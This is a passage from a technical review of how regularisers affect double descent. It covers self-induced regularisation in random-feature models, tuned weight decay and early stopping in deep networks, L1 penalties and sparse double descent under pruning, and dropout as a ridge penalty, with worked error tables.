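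Mei and Montanari call the cause self-induced regularisation. For a standard normal input, the output of an activation function splits into a constant, a linear part with variance A, and a remainder with variance R. For ReLU, A is 0.25 and R is about 0.091. Ridge regression on random features depends on a matrix that records how similar the network's features are for each pair of samples. In a very large network, the remainders of two different samples are almost unrelated, so R appears only on the diagonal of this matrix, where each sample is compared with itself. An L2 penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the nonlinearity acts like an L2 penalty even when none is applied.

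The critical value follows from the result for linear regression in the previous section. A very large random-feature network makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a total penalty, in that section's units, of

d(R + λn/d)/A

The best total penalty for that problem is dσ²/‖β‖², which is d/ρ. With λ = 0, the network already has a penalty of dR/A. If ρ is greater than A/R, which is about 2.75 for ReLU, this built-in penalty is stronger than the best one, and any positive λ increases the test error. If ρ is smaller, λ should make up the difference. For example, with ReLU, ρ = 1 and three samples per dimension, the best λ is about 0.053.

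The paper gives a longer expression for the critical value that contains n/d, but the sample size cancels out and leaves A/R. (The proposition as printed has its two cases the wrong way round, and the journal version that Mei and Montanari published in 2021 repeats the slip. The discussion, the plots and the proof all have a vanishing penalty as best above the critical value.)

Because of this equivalence, below the critical value a very large network with the best λ predicts exactly as well as tuned ridge regression on the d raw inputs. Above it, the network does slightly worse, because its built-in penalty is too strong and only a negative λ could offset it. Mei and Montanari prove that a second descent can end far below the first, but their model gives no example of a large nonlinear network that beats a well-tuned linear model.

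### The claim about smoothing the landscape

The claim credited to "Mei et al. 2019" is that five regularisers prevent double descent by smoothing the optimisation landscape, which is the training loss pictured as a height for every possible setting of the weights. Smoothing it would mean removing bumps and abrupt changes of slope, so that gradient descent could make faster and more reliable progress.

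In Mei and Montanari's analysis, the peak cannot be caused by difficulty in optimisation. They solve for the second-layer weights exactly instead of training them step by step, so the peak is a property of the best fit itself. The loss is also convex, with or without a penalty, meaning that it is bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Their theorems cover only one of the five regularisers, the L2 penalty. Mei and Montanari also mention a known correspondence between a positive λ and early stopping, which is not one of the five.

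An L2 penalty adds the same amount of curvature to the loss in every direction, which lowers the condition number and would let gradient descent converge faster. In this model, however, the peak shrinks because the penalty limits how much small singular values amplify errors in the solution. Faster convergence to the unpenalised solution would leave the peak as high as before. The paper comes closest to the claim in a remark about earlier work on linear regression, where it connects the explosion in variance at the threshold with a very large condition number. That remark concerns the cause of the peak and doesn't attribute any effect to regularisers.

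The "et al." in the citation raises a further doubt, since it normally indicates more than two authors. In those years Mei also worked with others on the landscape of empirical risk and on the mean-field theory of two-layer networks. Mei and Montanari summarise the mean-field approach as describing how the distribution of a very wide network's weights changes during training. This work could explain how Mei's name became attached to a claim about landscapes, but that is a guess.

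Later papers on double descent do not credit Mei with the idea either. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) proposes its own optimisation-based explanation and cites Mei and Montanari for how the variance and condition number behave at the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Nakkiran et al. and Hastie et al. to explain why the peak is rare in ordinary training.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes itself as the first systematic empirical study of how the smoothness of the loss relates to network size and exact fitting on natural images. This suggests that no well-known paper of 2019 had already explained five regularisers by smoothness. The 2022 paper also treats explicit regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation as confounders, and covers networks trained without them as well as in common settings. It measures how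 the loss changes as an input moves away from a training example, whereas the optimisation landscape concerns changes in the weights, so a network can be smooth in one sense and not in the other.

The attribution therefore appears to be a mistake. Mei and Montanari's paper supports only the narrower claim that, in random-feature regression, an L2 penalty tuned for each network size removes the peak. It offers no evidence about L1 penalties, dropout, data augmentation or batch normalisation. Whether a smoother landscape explains the effect of any regulariser is a separate question, and batch normalisation is the natural case to examine.

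## Weight decay and early stopping in deep networks

No one has yet proved that an L2 penalty removes the peak in a deep network. Every layer's weights change during training, and gradient descent approaches a fit step by step instead of solving for it directly. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly on small image classifiers and often with wrong labels added on purpose.

### Weight decay on CIFAR-100

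The main experiment is in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-100, with random crops and mirror images but no added label noise. They chose this setting because it produces a peak even with clean labels. Each network trained for a million steps, or about 2,500 passes through the data if each step used 128 images, as in the earlier *Deep Double Descent* experiments.

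With little or no weight decay, test error rose to a peak as the networks widened and then fell again. Choosing the best weight decay for each width made the curve "largely monotonic". The best value changed with width.

"Largely" allows for small rises, and the result covers one family of networks on one dataset. Strong weight decay made training unstable, so Nakkiran and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest training loss in the last 5,000 steps. This choice favours a closer fit to the training data, so it does not act as early stopping. After so many passes, unfinished training is also unlikely to explain the missing peak, so weight decay appears to have removed it.

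A fixed-penalty curve shows how test error changes as a network widens and every other setting stays the same. The tuned curve takes the lowest error among several such curves at each width, so it can be monotone even if every fixed-penalty curve rises somewhere. This difference reconciles the experiment with the earlier *Deep Double Descent*, in which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained the same family of networks with weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and still found the peak, both across widths and over training time. An arbitrary strength of weight decay does not prevent the peak, but tuning the strength at each width largely does. This tuning requires several full training runs per width.

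How much the penalty needs retuning depends on whether the model or the training set grows. In another experiment in the 2020 paper, which used 500 random features and small pictures of clothing, the best penalty changed little as the training set grew. The same is true of linear regression with isotropic inputs.

No one appears to have directly replicated the CIFAR-100 experiment in 2025 or 2026. The peak in test error is easy to reproduce, though, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows it again for a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier with shortcut connections between layers.

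### Test error against the strength of the penalty

Test error can have two low points as the penalty varies, which makes the penalty harder to tune. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in 2019, and Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) studied it in detail in *Regularization-wise double descent*. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to convergence on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, using many penalty strengths. As they weakened the penalty, test error fell, rose and fell again. The same happened with a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the five-layer network showed a milder version of this pattern.

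The two low points in the error were about equally good, one at the small penalties that practitioners normally use and the other at a much stronger penalty. A search that starts from a strong penalty and stops when the error begins to rise will find only one of them. That would have made little difference here, but a value between the two can be clearly worse than either.

### Several trade-offs added together

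Yilmaz and Heckel explain the double curve as a sum of ordinary U-shaped curves, one for each part of the model. Their theorem concerns linear regression with independent features and many more samples than features. Let g be the fraction of a feature's true weight that the fit recovers. The feature then adds approximately

S(1 − g)² + N·g²

to the test error. S is the feature's signal, meaning its variance times its squared true weight, and N is the label-noise variance divided by the number of samples. The first term is bias and falls as g rises, and the second is variance and grows. An L2 penalty λ, with squared errors averaged over the samples, gives g = v/(v + λ) for a feature of variance v. Each feature's U reaches its lowest point when λ equals N divided by the square of the true weight, whatever the feature's variance. A feature with a small true weight therefore needs a strong penalty,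 and one with a large true weight needs a weak one.

One of the paper's examples has two features with equal signal. The first has variance 1 and a true weight of 1.5, and the second has variance 0.0225 and a true weight of 10, so S is 2.25 for both. The table gives errors calculated from the formula at N = 2.25, the noise level at which fitting a feature completely is as bad as ignoring it. It excludes the unavoidable error.

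| Penalty λ | High-variance feature | Low-variance feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 0.03 | 2.12 | 1.15 | 3.27 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

At λ = 0.15 the fit already follows much of the noise in the first feature and has learned little about the second. No small singular values are involved, so this peak has a different cause from the one at the interpolation threshold.

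The remedy is to give each feature its own best penalty, which in the example is 1 for the first feature and 0.0225 for the second. The errors from both features then reach their low points together, and the total error drops to 2.25, compared with 3.27 for the best single penalty. This is the inverse weighting that Wu and Xu found to be best for linear regression, and it requires the same knowledge of the true weights.

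Yilmaz and Heckel tune the penalty on each layer of a neural network separately. They tried this on a two-layer network, using data from a linear model whose input variances shrink geometrically. With one penalty for both layers, test error had a peak as the penalty varied. A larger penalty on the second layer removed the peak and reduced the lowest test error.

The explanation is less secure for networks than for linear regression. Theorists often extend linear results to networks by assuming that the weights stay close to their starting values, which makes the network approximately linear in them. Yilmaz and Heckel show that this approximation holds only when the penalty is too weak to have much effect, and no peak occurs at such penalties.

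### Early stopping as a substitute for the penalty

Applied mathematicians used early stopping on unstable equations in the 1970s, and neural network researchers were using it by 1989. In least squares, its effect is close to that of the L2 penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) quantified how close the two are in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*.

They considered gradient descent from zero with very small steps. After training time t, it has recovered a fraction

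g = 1 − exp(−tv)

of the least-squares weight along a direction in which the training inputs have variance v. The L2 penalty recovers v/(v + λ). If λ = 1/t, the two fractions are similar. For tv = 0.1 they are 0.10 for early stopping and 0.09 for the penalty, for tv = 1 they are 0.63 and 0.50, and for tv = 10 they are almost 1 and 0.91. Both methods hold back the low-variance directions, but early stopping switches from ignoring a direction to fitting it more abruptly.

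Early stopping and weight decay never match in every direction. Stopping at time t is equivalent to applying a penalty of v/(exp(tv) − 1) in each direction, where v is the variance of the inputs in that direction. This penalty is close to 1/t when v is small and close to zero when v is large. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives error formulas for any starting weights and any schedule of step sizes.

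Ali and colleagues prove that, for any stopping time t and any training inputs, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/t. The same bound applies to predictions on new data if one averages over true weights with no preferred direction. When both methods are tuned under this averaging, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression.

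Under the same averaging, more data cannot make tuned ridge regression worse. If the stopping time is also tuned for each dataset, the error of early stopping above the unavoidable level can therefore rise by at most 22% as samples are added. The unpenalised solution to linear regression can have an arbitrarily high peak.

### Early stopping and the peak across model sizes

Deep networks mostly fit this pattern. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues report that double descent across model sizes often disappears when they stop training each network at its lowest test error. They attribute this to stopping before the network fits the training data exactly, which is where the peak would occur.

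They also found an exception in ResNet-18s of varying width on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where test error still peaked as width increased with optimal early stopping. They never saw extra data raise test error under optimal stopping, but they knew of no reason why it could not. Early stopping therefore makes the peak unlikely but does not rule it out.

### The peak over training time

Stopping early cuts off a network's curve of test error over training time but does not change its shape. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues described three kinds of curve for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In networks too small to fit the data, test error fell throughout training. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, had a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. In large networks, the error fell, rose and fell again. They attributed the rise to effective model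 complexity, which grows with training time and eventually passes the number of samples.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) disagree in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*. They explain the rise as a sum of U-shaped curves whose low points come at different times, the account they later extended to the L2 penalty. On this view, a peak over training time does not require an exact fit, and a model with fewer parameters than samples can also show one. They also measured bias and variance in a five-layer network during training. The variance increased steadily, whereas in double descent across model sizes it typically rises and then falls.

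In the two-feature example, with a step size of 0.05 for both features and N = 2.25 as before, test error falls to 3.31 at step 14, climbs to 4.07 around step 80, and falls to 3.38 at step 616 before rising again. This peak is higher than the 3.48 under an L2 penalty because early stopping moves more abruptly from ignoring a feature to fitting it. At a lower noise level, N = 1.5, the penalty curve has only one low point, while the curve over training time still rises from 3.06 to 3.35. Yilmaz and Heckel's two-layer network showed the opposite pattern, with a peak as penalty strength varied but none over training time. The correspondence between early stopping and L2 penalties therefore does not reliably predict whether a particular curve has a peak.

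Multiplying the second feature's step size by about 44 makes the network learn both features at the same pace. The peak disappears, and the lowest error falls from 3.31 to 2.25. Heckel and Yilmaz applied this idea to the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They calculated how strongly its outputs respond to each weight at the start of training and found that the final layer would learn much faster than the convolutional layers. Giving the final layer a smaller step size removed the peak and lowered the best error early stopping could achieve. Smaller steps in the later half of a ResNet-18 had a similar effect on its peak.

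Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, removed the peak by finishing the final layer's training at once instead of slowing it. They trained a ResNet-18 as usual, and at each point replaced the final layer's weights with the values that an approximate formula gives for infinitely long training. The peak disappeared at every level of label noise they tried, up to 40%, and whenever there was label noise, test error was also lower than with standard training. They regard this as a counterexample to the effective complexity hypothesis, since the network goes from a partial to a nearly exact fit without a rise in test error. Slowing the final layer and finishing its training at once have little in common except that both change its pace relative to the other layers, which supports the view that differences in pace matter.

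They attribute the second descent to some features of the data that are informative but slow to learn. When they kept only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the training images, the peak disappeared, but test error got worse because the discarded detail was useful.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduced the peak in test error over training time and found that it disappeared when the label noise was removed. The final layer was partly at fault, since a new linear classifier fitted to the network's internal features with clean labels was more accurate than the network itself. But the features also deteriorated while test accuracy was falling.

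### Weight decay and early stopping together

Yilmaz and Heckel also combined weight decay and early stopping on the five-layer network, again with 20% label noise on CIFAR-10. Stopping each run at its best point removed the peak in test error as penalty strength varied, and tuning weight decay removed the peak over training time. Using both gave a much lower minimum test error than using either alone.

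In the second result, tuned weight decay fully removes the peak because it changes the course of training, so the network can keep training without a peak in test error. Early stopping only selects a better point in each run. The combination did much better, so the two methods are not interchangeable in this network, although they nearly are in least squares.

### When stopping early is worthwhile

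The usual rule is to stop training when the error on held-out data has not improved for a while. This finds the first low point in the error, which is a mistake if a second, lower one comes later. To find out when this happens, Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet-18s of four widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% label noise, using ten random seeds for each combination.

Below 2.5% noise, no network had a peak over training time. At the standard width, noise between 2.5% and 5% produced a peak, and the lowest error came at the end of training, so stopping early did harm. At 10% noise, the first low point was lower than the later one, and the usual early stopping rule worked. In a wider network, early stopping still did harm at up to 7.5% noise. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) likewise treats CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise as a case in which longer training beats conventional early stopping.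 Its method, which drops individual examples from training instead of ending the whole run, lost no accuracy there.

More recent experiments suggest that early stopping matters less for large deep networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. A fifth of the images were cars with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. In shallow networks, and in those with fixed random features, the error on new images of cats and dogs rose as the networks memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after memorising every car, and it hardly rose afterwards. The same was true with data augmentation and a more typical training recipe, and with up to 80% random labels.

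This seems to conflict with Stephenson and Lee's result at 10% noise. One possible reason is that the cars never appear in the test set, so memorising them may interfere less with the real task. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on cats and dogs. The deep networks still deteriorated less than the shallow ones, though some had a visible gap between their best and final error under one of the two training recipes. With two classes, half of all random labels are correct by chance, so randomising 20% of the labels makes only about 10% of them wrong. The studies also differ in the number of classes and the size of the training set, and it is not clear which difference matters.

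Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also exactly solved the simpler case of kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with each training example and behave like very wide networks with fixed features. As in the previous section, the nonlinear part of the model acts as a built-in L2 penalty. Early stopping helps only if this penalty is too weak for the amount of label noise. The ratio of the penalty to the strength of the model's linear part must be at least 0.94 for early stopping to give no benefit when 10% of the labels are random, and at least 1.45 when 20% are. The ratio is about 0.36 for a very wide ReLU network with random features, so early stopping would help at any noise level.

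If the built-in penalty is exactly right, fitting every label gives a lower test error than stopping at any earlier time. If it is too weak, adding an explicit L2 penalty can reach the same lowest error, but early stopping cannot. In the plotted case, early stopping beats training to the end by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. The theory shows that fitting random labels need not do harm, but it does not explain the deep networks, which learn their features during training.

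## L1 penalties and pruning

L1 penalties set some weights to exactly zero. Most of the theory about them covers models that fit the training data exactly, where the penalty is vanishingly small. In this limit, the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold is as high with an L1 penalty as with an L2 penalty, and another peak can appear beyond the threshold.

### How an L1 penalty selects weights

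An L1 penalty can push a small weight all the way to zero, because the slope of the weight's absolute value stays just as steep however small the weight is. The slope of a squared weight shrinks to zero along with the weight, so an L2 penalty hardly affects a weight that is already small.

Suppose the inputs are perpendicular and equally strong, and least squares gives weights of 3, 1 and 0.2. An L2 penalty that halves the first weight also halves the others, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. An L1 penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from each weight, stopping at zero. Subtracting 0.5 gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A stronger L1 penalty leaves fewer nonzero weights.

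The lasso is least squares with an L1 penalty. With more parameters than samples, it approaches the minimum L1-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, as the penalty goes to zero. Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, prove that in very large problems this solution has about as many non-zero weights as there are samples. With 100 samples and 1,000 inputs, for example, it uses about 100 inputs.

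### The peak at the threshold

*Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error* (Mitra, 2019) compares L1 and L2 penalties in linear regression as their strength goes to zero. Below the interpolation threshold, both give ordinary least squares, so their errors are identical. Both errors become infinite at the threshold and fall at about the same rate just beyond it, differing only in larger models.

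The table shows a case without label noise, with 160 samples and a target that depends on about 40 of 200 candidate inputs. Models with fewer than 200 inputs leave out some of the candidates, and larger models add irrelevant inputs. A model that always predicts zero would score 1. The figures follow from Mitra's equations for very large problems.

| Inputs in the model | Error, L2 limit | Error, L1 limit |
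|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 144 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 160 | infinite | infinite |
| 176 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 16,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The omitted inputs act as noise and cause the peak. Once the model includes all 200 candidates, the L1 solution recovers the target exactly, even with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. The L2 solution spreads weight over the irrelevant inputs and gets steadily worse. Exact recovery ends at about 4.7 inputs per sample, or 750 inputs. (Mitra gives a limit of 18.7 inputs per sample, but this comes from an error in a late step, and the paper's earlier equations give 4.7.) With unlimited inputs, both solutions do no better than always predicting zero.

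Mitra concludes that the peak does not mark where good predictions begin. In this example, they begin at 200 inputs, when the model includes all the relevant ones. With more than 200 samples, this would happen before the threshold, and without label noise there would be no peak.

Mitra's equations describe infinitely large problems, while *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree* (2020) bounds the error of the minimum L1-norm solution (also called basis pursuit) for finite ones. The error must fall from its peak as inputs are added, and the bound keeps falling until the number of inputs is exponential in the number of samples. The bound does not depend on the length of the true weight vector, whereas a longer vector raises the error of the minimum L2-norm solution.

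### A further peak beyond the threshold

Li and Wei prove that the test error of the minimum L1-norm solution can have more than two descents. They assume independent Gaussian inputs, noisy labels and a fixed share of non-zero true weights. The error always falls just past the threshold, and it falls again when the number of inputs is very large. It rises between these two falls if the share of non-zero weights is small enough for the noise level. The error then has three descents, including the usual one below the threshold.

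The next table covers one of the paper's examples, in which 1% of the true weights are non-zero, the noise has variance 1 and the signal has variance 2. No model can therefore have a test error below 1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 3. The first two columns of errors come from the paper's formulas for exact fits, and the last comes from a related formula for the lasso, using the best penalty at each size.

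| Inputs per sample | Minimum L2 norm | Minimum L1 norm | Lasso, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The minimum L1-norm solution has its lowest error at around four inputs per sample, where it clearly beats the L2 solution. By 50 inputs per sample, it is worse than always predicting zero. The last descent is very slow and only brings the error back towards 3, so it does not justify using a larger model.

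Small singular values do not explain this second rise. In the example, the total signal stays the same as inputs are added, so each relevant input carries less of it. According to the formulas, the solution includes nearly all the relevant inputs at four inputs per sample but only about a tenth at 50. It still needs about one active weight per sample to fit the labels exactly, so most of its weights fit noise. Li and Wei also ran simulations with 100 samples and a fixed 30 relevant inputs, and the error again had three descents.

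### Tuning the L1 penalty

Tuning removes both peaks in the last column of the table. The error still rises down the column because the signal is divided among more weights. Moving up the column corresponds to adding samples for a fixed set of inputs, and the error never rises in that direction.

In a numerical illustration by Patil and colleagues, the error of the optimally tuned lasso was monotone in the ratio of parameters to samples, but a fixed penalty did not guarantee this. Their theorems cover only ridge regression, so the evidence for the tuned lasso is weaker than for the tuned L2 penalty.

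In *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022), Bosch, Panahi and colleagues extended exact error formulas to random-feature networks with an L1 penalty on the second layer. Their method reduces the calculation to an optimisation over four numbers, which makes it practical to compute the error at any penalty and width. The theorems do not establish whether the error is monotone when the penalty is tuned.

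No published study appears to have trained ordinary neural networks of many widths with an L1 penalty tuned at each width, as the CIFAR-100 experiment did with weight decay. The closest is *Manipulating Sparse Double Descent* (Zhang, 2024), a short paper that trained two-layer networks with 5 to 100 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. At each of six widths, test performance fell, rose and fell again as the L1 penalty increased. The paper plots performance against penalty strength at each width, so it does not show how the best result changes with width.

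Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, theoretically studied a related penalty, path regularisation, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. Yu attributes the rise in error with width to shrinkage by the penalty rather than overfitting. A penalty strength that is the same at every width cannot remove the rise without losing the theory's guarantees. Yu does not claim that this explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty.

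### Pruning traces the curve in reverse

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network, usually to reduce the resources needed to run it. He, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Sparse Double Descent* that moderate pruning can make overfitting worse. Many researchers had expected pruning to reduce overfitting, since a smaller network has less capacity to memorise.

They trained a network, deleted the fifth of its weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. After ten rounds of this, about 11% of the weights remain. With a fifth or more of the training labels wrong, test accuracy went through four phases:

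- **Light pruning:** accuracy hardly changed.
- **Near the threshold:** test accuracy dropped and then began to recover, around the point where the network could no longer fit every training label.
- **High sparsity:** accuracy rose, often with more than 90% of the weights gone.
- **Extreme sparsity:** the network lost useful information and accuracy collapsed.

Pruning a large network follows the double-descent curve from right to left, starting beyond the peak and moving back over it. More label noise made the drop in accuracy occur with less pruning, just as it moves the peak to larger models.

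The pattern appeared in a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, in the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a larger ResNet on a reduced version of ImageNet. It appeared whichever weights He and colleagues deleted, even when they chose them at random, and however they retrained the network. They did not see it without label noise, but they suggest that random variation could hide a small peak or that the peak could fall between the sparsity levels they tested.

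Plotting each network's best accuracy during training, instead of its final accuracy, largely removed the drop. Early stopping therefore removes most of the peak in test error here, as it usually does when network width varies.

### Adding an L2 penalty

Quétu and Tartaglione (2023), in *Dodging the Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated these experiments with and without an L2 penalty of 0.0001. They used label noise of 10%, 20% and 50%, and pruned up to 99.9% of the weights. In the small network on handwritten digits, the penalty turned the drop in accuracy into a plateau. In ResNet-18, the drop remained on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every noise level.

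The ResNet-18 result is less surprising given that He and colleagues had already used weight decay of 0.0001 for that network. Quétu and Tartaglione therefore also varied the penalty, on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. Even an extremely strong penalty did not remove the peak in test loss, and it kept the network from learning the whole training set. They conclude that an L2 penalty can prevent double descent in regression but is not enough for harder classification tasks.

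That conclusion goes too far, because tuned weight decay largely removed the peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, which was also a classification task. The two results do not conflict, because Nakkiran and colleagues tuned the penalty at each width, while Quétu and Tartaglione kept each penalty fixed throughout pruning. The experiments also differ in label noise and in how the networks were made smaller.

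A fixed penalty did remove the peak in another type of network. Quétu, Milovanović and Tartaglione (2023), in *Sparse Double Descent in Vision Transformers*, pruned a Transformer that classifies images. At the usual penalty of 0.03, the peak appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with added label noise, and on a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labelling errors. On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, increasing the penalty first moved the peak to less heavily pruned networks and flattened it, and a penalty of 1 removed it. A penalty of 1 also removed it at 20% noise, but 50% noise required a penalty of 3. These values are not comparable with those for ResNet-18, which was trained with a different optimiser and step size.

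The stronger penalty made the Transformer harder to compress because it left the weights closer together in size, so fewer were clearly dispensable. A follow-up, *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023), notes that using the stronger penalty and stopping pruning early saves computation but gives a less sparse and less accurate model than pruning all the way without the stronger penalty. Removing the peak is therefore not always the best choice when the aim is a small network.

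### Other ways to avoid the peak

Because of the peak, stopping pruning when accuracy first drops can also miss a smaller, more accurate network. In *DSD²*, Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) pruned a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Stopping at the first drop gave 60% accuracy with 36% of the weights removed, while continuing gave 75% accuracy with over 99% removed.

Quétu and Tartaglione avoided the peak with distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher network's predictions as well as the labels. It worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at all three noise levels, even when the teacher had not been pruned. In the 20% noise example, accuracy rose to 82% with an unpruned teacher and 87% with a pruned one. They attribute this to regularisation passed from the teacher to the student. Cleaner training targets may also contribute, since the teacher's predictions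 had 80% of the weight in the student's loss. Pruning the teacher first roughly doubles the total computation.

The evidence on flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the training loss, is mixed. He et al. tested whether highly pruned networks do well because they settle in flat minima. They restored the deleted weights at zero and continued training with small steps. The networks soon moved away from where they had settled, overfitted badly and ended in sharper regions than networks that had never been pruned. Flatness therefore does not seem to explain the recovery at high sparsity.

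Training for flat minima may still help. *SAFE* (2025) compares an ordinary pruning method with one that also optimises for flat minima. At 25% label noise, the ordinary method's accuracy fell until 80% of the weights were removed, rose to 79% at 90% sparsity and dropped to 77% at 95%. The second method showed no such pattern and was more accurate overall. This suggests that flatness can be a useful regulariser, but the comparison does not show that a smoother loss removed the peak.

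## Dropout

In linear regression, dropout averaged over its random deletions is an L2 penalty, so at a well-chosen rate it should remove the peak as ridge regression does. In *Dropout Drops Double Descent*, Yang and Suzuki (2023) describe their study as the first to examine how dropout affects the curve. They derived the penalty and found no peak in their experiments, but their theorem applies only to dropout rates much higher than those they tested.

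### Dropout as a ridge penalty

Linear regression has no hidden units to switch off, so Yang and Suzuki apply dropout to the inputs. Each entry of the data matrix keeps its value with probability g and otherwise becomes zero. They choose the coefficients that minimise the squared error averaged over all possible patterns of zeros.

Take one sample with inputs xⱼ and weights βⱼ. Under random deletions its prediction has mean g·Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ and variance g(1 − g)·Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ². The average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. At test time the model keeps every input and uses the weights wⱼ = gβⱼ to compensate. In terms of these weights, the total over all samples is

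Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + ((1 − g)/g)·Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ²

where cⱼ is the sum of squares of input j over the training set. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight, of strength cⱼ(1 − g)/g.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) had already described dropout in linear regression as ridge regression on inputs rescaled to equal length. If the inputs are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, this is close to weighting the penalty by the covariance, and it has the same guarantee and drawback. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) similarly finds that randomly masking inputs makes the data effectively isotropic, which leads to low variance but high bias in large problems.

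Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, prove that the averaged solution shrinks the training labels towards zero even when there are more parameters than samples. It therefore never fits noisy labels exactly. As with the L2 penalty, dropout counts as removing the peak if the test error curve does not rise.

### The best rate depends on the sample size

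With inputs of variance 1, each cⱼ is about n, so the penalty is about n(1 − g)/g. Yang and Suzuki's main example has 500 inputs, label noise of variance 0.25 and true weights of length 1. With 500 samples and g = 0.8, this formula gives 500 × 0.2/0.8 = 125, the best ridge penalty for this problem. The penalties on individual weights typically differ from this by about 8 because the inputs are random.

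The best ridge penalty stays at 125 for every sample size, but the dropout penalty grows with n if g is fixed. Setting n(1 − g)/g equal to 125 gives

g = n/(n + 125)

so the best g rises with the number of samples. The table shows the test error above the unavoidable 0.25, calculated from the ridge formulas with every cⱼ set to n.

| Samples | Best g | Error without dropout | Error at g = 0.8 | Error at best g |
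|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A fixed g of 0.8 removes the peak here and does little harm up to 1,000 samples, but by 2,000 samples it gives a higher error than no dropout. With unlimited data, the error at g = 0.8 would level off at 0.04 because every weight stays a fifth too small. Clara and colleagues similarly give an example in which the rescaled weights never converge to the true ones.

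A fixed g amounts to a fixed per-sample penalty, so it can also leave a peak when the labels are noisy enough, as Patil and colleagues proved for ridge regression. If the label noise has variance 4 instead of 0.25, the formulas show the error at g = 0.8 rising from 1.84 with 125 samples to 2.80 with 400, then falling to 1.50 with 1,000. The best g at 400 samples is 0.17, which lowers the error to 0.86.

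### The experiments

Yang and Suzuki kept g at 0.8, a value they call pseudo-optimal, and found that test error in synthetic linear regression fell steadily with sample size for several numbers of inputs. Test error also fell steadily as the training set grew when they trained a random-feature network with dropout on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

To study model size, they fixed the sample size at 500 and varied the number of inputs. They describe the resulting curves as decreasing. In their set-up, however, adding inputs also changes the task, because the same total signal is spread over more inputs. Under the ridge formula, the error at the best g then rises from 0.18 with 250 inputs to 0.64 with 1,000. Dropout can remove the peak in this setting, but it cannot make the larger models better than the smaller ones.

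The network experiments used five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10, with a dropout layer just before the final layer. With clean labels, the networks trained for 10,000 passes through the data using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With 20% label noise, they trained for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Yang and Suzuki report that dropout removed the double descent in both cases. Test error alone cannot rule out that the peak moved beyond the widest network. However, the long training makes it unlikely that the peak was missing only because training stopped too early.

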